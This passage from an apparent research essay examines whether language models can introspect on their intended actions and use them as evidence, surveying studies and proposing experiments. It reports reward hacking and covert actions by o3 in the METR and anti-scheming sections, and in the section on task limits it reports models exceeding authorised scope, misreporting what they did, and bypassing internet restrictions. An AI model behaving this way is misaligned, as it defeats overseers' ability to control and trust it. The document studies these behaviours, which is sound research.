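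An injected thought is neither an intended action nor a goal, since the model was not going to do anything with it. These experiments show that an internal state can sometimes cause a model to report it, but they do not show that models can report their intentions. The claim that they can depends on the test with the inserted word.

### Learned dispositions

Other studies test whether models can describe their own general behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without describing the behaviour to them. Lindsey reports that a model trained to take risks calls itself "risk-seeking" when asked how it decides between two lotteries.

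Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed knowledge in 2025. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by giving a certain weight to each attribute. In a choice between flats, for example, a short journey to work might count twice as much as an extra bedroom. The weights were random, so a model could not guess them from what people usually prefer. According to Lindsey, the models could report their weights accurately without seeing their past choices, and further training improved their reports.

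Both studies concern what shapes a model's choices, rather than an action it intends. A taste for risk is a way of choosing rather than a goal, because it does not specify an outcome the model is trying to bring about. The weights are closer to goals, since they determine what the model looks for in each choice. In the equation I = f(U), both belong to f, the process that turns circumstances into an intended action. A model could therefore know its taste for risk or its weights without knowing what it intends to do, just as a man who knows he is impatient may not notice that he is about to interrupt someone.

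A model could work out what it was about to choose from its knowledge of its weights. But anyone else who knew the weights could make the same calculation, and the answer would be wrong whenever something other than the weights influenced the choice.

It is also unclear how the models arrive at these reports. Training a model to take risks may make everything connected with risk more likely, including the word "risk-seeking" when it describes itself. Wang and colleagues found that a model can describe its new disposition even if the only change is a single pattern added to its activations. Lindsey takes this to suggest that the model introspects. But a pattern that makes risky choices more likely might also make talk of risk more likely. The report would then be accurate and grounded, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself.

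### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan asked in 2025 whether it makes sense to speak of introspection in language models. Lindsey quotes their definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Talk about thoughts and feelings does not meet this standard if the model merely learned it from human writing.

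Song and colleagues think the standard is still too low, because a model can meet it just by reading its own transcript. Suppose someone tricks a model into ignoring its rules, and the model later infers this from its own strange answers. Its internal state caused the answers, and the answers led to the report, but any other reader could have reached the same conclusion. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method that requires no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access.

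An experiment on privileged access needs a second model with the same information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of the answers they would give in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same records of the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. They conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

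Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself well only because nothing else resembles it so closely. They found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that they predict themselves no better than this trend would suggest. Suppose a model correctly predicts 40 per cent of a very different model's answers, 55 per cent of a related model's and 70 per cent of a near copy's. If it predicts 72 per cent of its own answers, similarity explains almost all of its success, but if it predicts 90 per cent, something else is probably helping.

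A model that predicts itself by similarity may in effect be trying out the question and seeing what answer it gives. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, and accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but does not think this shows that they examine their own processing. Models also predict themselves poorly when the question does not favour any answer. Laine and colleagues asked models which of two rules they would use in a situation where either would work, and every model they tested scored only slightly above chance.

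The dispute affects whether a model's intention can serve as evidence. If a second model can predict the first model's choice from the same text as well as the first model can, the first model's report of its intention could help only a weaker reasoner, as knowing a master's intended move helps a beginner at Go.

In the injection experiments, a model that detects and names the concept before writing anything about it has an advantage over an outsider. A second model that saw only the conversation could do no better than chance at telling which trials contained an injection. These results are compatible with the studies by Song and by Binder, because those studies examined behaviour that a model would produce naturally, whereas an injected concept comes from an experimenter. Some models have limited access to some internal states, but nobody has shown that this access helps them predict their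 own ordinary choices better than a sufficiently similar model could.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic published in July 2026 for finding which concepts a model is in a position to report. The lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*). If an activation usually makes the model more likely to write about France, the lens treats it as a representation of France that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the full set of these representations the J-space.

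*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) finds that a model can report the contents of its J-space, call them up on request, and use them for intermediate steps when it reasons without writing anything down. The paper compares the J-space with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate thought. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache examine this comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They wrote it after several exchanges with Lindsey, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so it is an informed opinion and not an independent replication.

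The study links what Claude can report to what it can use. Once "France" is in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, an online summary of the findings, Claude still conversed normally when the researchers blocked the J-space, but it lost its more advanced abilities. This suggests that the states a model can report also contribute to its reasoning.

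However, most of the J-space's contents are not intentions. A model that thinks of France on the way to answering "Paris" is not about to write "France". Even a word it deliberately keeps in mind may not be one it will write. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the middle layers represented aquariums strongly, but the representation faded by the last layer and did not affect the text. To use a concept in its J-space as evidence of what it was about to do, a model would have to distinguish the words it was going to write from those it was only thinking about.

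Acting on an intention also differs from using the knowledge that one has it. The planned word "rabbit" affects the words that lead up to it, just as a plan to go to the station affects which turnings a driver takes. Pearl's smoker must know that he has an urge before he can treat it as evidence. The rhyming experiments did not require the model to recognize that it was planning to write "rabbit", let alone to consider why.

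An experimenter could test whether a model knows what it intends by interrupting it at a line break and asking which word it will use to end the next line. If the experimenter then changed the planned word, and both the model's answer and its line changed to match, the model would have reported an intended action before carrying it out. The experimenter would still need to rule out that the model chose a word in response to the question and then kept to it.

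## Whether language models act on what they know of themselves

Even if a language model could report the word it was about to write, acting on that knowledge would require it to work out what would happen if it wrote something else, and to use the answer to decide what to write. Researchers have tested parts of this separately, by asking models counterfactual questions about the world and about their own choices, and by observing what they do when a forbidden shortcut is available.

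### Counterfactual questions about the world

For several years the usual test of formal causal reasoning was CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Recent models regularly score above 90 per cent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that such scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple statistical method that does no causal reasoning, reached 87 per cent using superficial features of the questions. When the researchers deleted the causal diagram and the background assumptions, without which the questions have no definite answer, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

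CLadder includes questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, the quantity behind the counterfactual decision criterion. A program can answer nearly all of these by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Models may have learned such shortcuts in training, since copies of CLadder's questions are on many public websites. Four open models that had probably not seen the questions scored between 52 and 64 per cent. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80 per cent.

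*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,200 formal counterfactual questions that use invented names. Most models scored about as well as random guessing, although they improved considerably when a procedure led them through the reasoning and let them backtrack. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that models with high scores on CLadder still did no better than chance on CounterBench. This is surprising, because leading models can do mathematics far harder than the sprinkler calculation. The wording of the questions may partly explain the result, so it does not prove that these models cannot compute a counterfactual.

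*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives a better idea of where the difficulty lies by comparing questions about interventions with counterfactual questions that require a model to infer a hidden value from what happened. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems adapted from school mathematics.

| Model | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 39.0 |
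| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1 | 82.2 |

Some earlier tests missed this difference because they left nothing to infer about the situation. One asked models to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where the answer is 100. The unusual base is given, so a model only has to suppose it. In the sprinkler example, a model would first have to infer the season, just as Pearl's smoker has to infer what sort of evening he is having. The models in the table are old, and newer ones may do better.

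Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Typical faults were omitting causal steps and drifting back to real-world facts. The ranking deserves some caution because the grader, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5.

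A model can also fail by not committing to an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a test in which models labelled 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on further information. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92 per cent of the time. It scored 20 per cent on the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 per cent. Such caution would be little help to an agent that has to decide whether to override its inclination.

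### A model of the world without a model of oneself

Benchmarks measure what models say in answer to questions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. The agent is in a world with a finite number of states, each of which can be reached from every other, and it always sees which state it is in. If it takes action a in state s, the next state is s' with a fixed probability P(s' | s, a). Its goals consist of subgoals, such as getting a key and then opening a door.

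Suppose that for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who knows how the agent acts when given each goal can then estimate every probability P in its world with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with probability 1/2 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one reveals the probability just as accurately if it can handle 101 subgoals, since √(0.5/(100 × 0.5)) is also 0.1.

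The proof uses goals that give the agent a choice. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with unknown probability. The agent must pull the lever 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. If it switches from "more than" to "at most" when k reaches about 30, it is acting as though the gate opens 30 per cent of the time. An agent that was badly wrong about this probability would often choose the harder goal and fail.

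A sufficiently capable agent's behaviour therefore contains an accurate model of its world, even if nobody built one into it. But the probabilities in this model, P(s' | s, a), take the action as given. They describe what would follow from each action, not which action the agent is about to take, so an agent could have a perfect model of this kind and no information about itself. They also belong to Pearl's level of doing, and Richens and colleagues say that a world model needs further structural assumptions to support counterfactuals.

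The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which leaves no hidden factor for an intention to reveal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their world, but a model of the hidden parts is not a model of the agent itself. The theorem does not show that an agent uses the model its behaviour contains.

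### What would have changed the model's answer?

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models a counterfactual question about themselves. For one task, a model predicted from a person's age and level of education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answer switched from yes to no. They then asked the model to change the person's details so that it would have given the opposite answer, and checked by showing it the changed details in a new conversation. They repeated this with house prices and heart disease.

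The seven models nearly always found a change that worked, with an average success rate of 97 per cent in the income task, but their changes were usually far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make itself predict a price above $1.5 million, it described the largest house allowed in 46 per cent of cases. A model needs hardly any self-knowledge to predict that it would give such a house a high price.

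When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' success rate on the income task fell to 36 per cent because they changed too little. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

The models seemed not to be predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never considered how it would answer, and it often wrote as if the answers came from another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. Inconsistent answers do not explain the models' failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of the changes that had failed still failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 could always tell which of several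 changes was smallest.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had already found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual explanations. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. If so, training may fix the weakness, since the models that Binder and colleagues trained on records of their own behaviour learned to predict some of it. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in these tests.

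These questions concern f in the equation I = f(U), the process that produces a model's intentions. A model that does not know f will find it hard to work out from an inclination what circumstances led to it. It would have to rely on records of its past inclinations instead, and to use them it would have to know its present inclination.

### When a model settles on an action

A model can use its inclination only if it has one before it finishes deliberating. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to cross a small grid, collecting a key and opening a door on the way. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction at once. This choice is the action the model would take if it deliberated no further,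 so it matches the definition of an intended action.

In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the direction it eventually chose, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four directions. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The model changed its preference six times on average before settling, and it typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When it also stated a decision, it had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

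The model therefore often has an intention it has not yet put into words, and plenty of time to act differently. But the researchers' questions were about the grid, so the experiment does not show whether the model could have reported what it was inclined to do.

In three selected examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These examples cannot show how often this happens. The researchers also used a broader measure of how much an action loses, judged by the model's own apparent beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27, so it helped the model act on what it knew.

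### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Pearl's smoker is drawn to something he has rejected, so models that cheat on tests are a closer parallel than the blunder of walking into a wall. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes models from several developers that got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the work. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks. On one task in another collection, where it could see how the scoring worked, it eventually did so in every run.

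METR asked o3 whether its plan or action matched the user's intention. After one plan, o3 answered no ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling it in advance to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference to how often it cheated. Even when told that the task would help scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

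This partly fits the definition of temptation, since models say in general terms that they would never cheat and often disown the cheating afterwards. But nobody has shown that their preference or judgement shifts when they cheat. Training that rewarded high scores may instead have given o3 a steady tendency to pursue them, whatever it says about cheating.

Taking the shortcut may not be akrasia either, since that would require o3 to judge the shortcut wrong while taking it. METR asked its question after o3 had produced the plan, so o3 may have formed its judgement only then, by reading the plan as anyone else could. METR also suggests that a model may regard some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. The results do show that o3 could recognise some of its shortcuts as unwanted, and that this ability did not stop it from taking them.

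OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes a way to get models to admit such conduct. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession stating whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting a violation does not lower the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

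A model confesses after it acts, so the confession cannot prevent the act. Training also deliberately keeps the confession from affecting the model's reward for the act, so honesty does not lower that reward. But Pearl's challenge requires a model to use what it knows about its action to change that action. A developer could ask for the same kind of report on a plan before the model carries it out, and let the model revise the plan. The model might then have a reason to hide things, because an honest report could lead to a lower score.

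### Reasoning from a rule

Developers have also trained models to reason about rules before they act. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether this training prevents covert actions. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers taught o3 and the smaller o4-mini principles against such actions and trained both models to consult these principles in their reasoning. In varied tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

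Some of this improvement may come from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Their written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it mentioned a test and more if it did not. Awareness may not account for all of such a large fall in covert actions, but their rate outside a test could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

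Even if the whole improvement is real, it shows a different ability from the one Pearl describes. A model that reasons from a rule checks whether the rule permits an action. It has to identify what it is about to do, but it gets the same answer whoever proposed the action. To reason from its intention, a model must also work out why it is inclined to act this way and what that inclination reveals about the situation.

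For example, suppose a tenth of an agent's tasks come with a faulty scoring test. The agent is inclined to skip a check on 60 per cent of the faulty tasks and 5 per cent of the others. When it notices this inclination, the probability that the test is faulty rises from 0.10 to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06/0.105 ≈ 0.57

A rule against skipping checks would make the agent carry out the check. Unlike the rule, the agent's inclination gives it a reason to tell the user that the test may be broken.

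Rules work even when an inclination isn't evidence of anything. Like the smoker's resolution, they also spare the agent a calculation that temptation might distort. But the agent still has to apply the rule to what it is doing.

### Staying within the limits of a task

More recent models still have trouble with this. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and communicating its actions.

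Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A more persistent model might treat a limit on its authority as another obstacle. OpenAI plans to investigate why the model did worse in this respect and to keep refining it.

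Press accounts of these tests do not establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra knew that it was exceeding its authority. More direct evidence about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested that model in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

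In those runs the model had the relevant rule, considered the action beforehand and recognised the problem, but it found a reason to make an exception, as a smoker trying to quit might on his birthday. However, OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The institute still counted these actions as failures to follow instructions.

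Another OpenAI model bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training on 20 September. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. On this account, outside supervision stopped the model, rather than any conclusion it reached about its own conduct.

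### A direct test of Pearl's challenge

No published experiment seems to have let a language model use its own intended action as evidence and measured whether this improved its decisions. Two studies sound similar but address different questions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses an outside procedure to infer, from what an agent did, what it would have done in another situation. The agent does not use this inference to choose. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) works out what would have happened if a user had given a system different instructions, so the intent in its title is the user's.

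An experimenter could build a direct test from the coin game. The model would choose between two options, A and B, and each round would go as follows:

1. The experimenter tosses a coin that the model cannot see. Heads makes A the losing option, and tails makes B the losing option.
2. She adds a pattern to the model's activations that inclines it towards one option. She picks the losing option 80 per cent of the time. The text the model reads is the same in every case.
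3. In a separate copy of the conversation, she makes the model choose at once. This reveals its intended action.
4. In the original conversation, the model deliberates and then chooses.

The experimenter would tell the model that going against its first inclination wins 80 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the model would have to discover this from its results. In either version, the experimenter must not train the model between rounds, because training could reverse the inclination, and the model would then win without noticing what it was inclined to do.

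If the added pattern always determines the immediate choice, the odds are the same as in the original coin game. The model could win half the time by ignoring its inclination, so only a score above 50 per cent would clearly show that it had used the inclination as evidence.

This standard is demanding. Suppose the model detects and opposes its inclination in a fraction d of the rounds, and acts on it without noticing in the rest. It wins with probability 0.8d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.2 + 0.6d, which exceeds 50 per cent only if d is more than a half. If it detected its inclination in about a fifth of the rounds, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, it would win only 32 per cent of the time. It could raise this to 56 per cent by choosing at random whenever it noticed nothing. The experimenter would then need about 540 rounds for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing its score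 from 50 per cent.

A high score could have other explanations, so the test needs several comparisons:

- In some sets of rounds, the experimenter reverses the payoffs and tells the model that following its inclination wins 80 per cent of the time. A model with a fixed habit of contradicting itself would now lose.
- In others, she chooses the pattern without regard to the coin. The model should still oppose its inclination, but it should win only half the time. If it wins more, it is getting information about the coin in some other way.
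- A second copy of the model reads the same text without any added pattern. It should also win half the time, unless the text gives something away.
- She tells the model in words which option it is inclined towards. If it wins 80 per cent of the time only with this help, it can reason from an intention but cannot detect one. If it does badly even with this help, the fault lies in its reasoning or in its ability to act on the result.

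The experimenter must also decide whether the model may write down a first guess. A model that writes "A", reads it and then chooses B is using its inclination as evidence, but it learned of that inclination by reading text that anyone could read. Pearl's wording does not exclude this. To show introspection as well, the model would have to succeed without writing anything before its final choice.

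An inclination that an experimenter adds may differ from one that arises in ordinary work, and nothing about the coin game is tempting. The example of the faulty scoring tests could be turned into a more natural experiment. The experimenter would tell a model how often its own past shortcuts had coincided with faulty tests, then see whether it reported more faults when it was next inclined to take a shortcut. For comparison, the same shortcut would be proposed on similar tasks by another program, whose shortcuts had no connection with faulty tests. A model that was only applying a rule would respond in the same way whether the shortcut was its own idea or the other program's, whereas one that reasoned from its own intention would report more faults only when the idea was its own.
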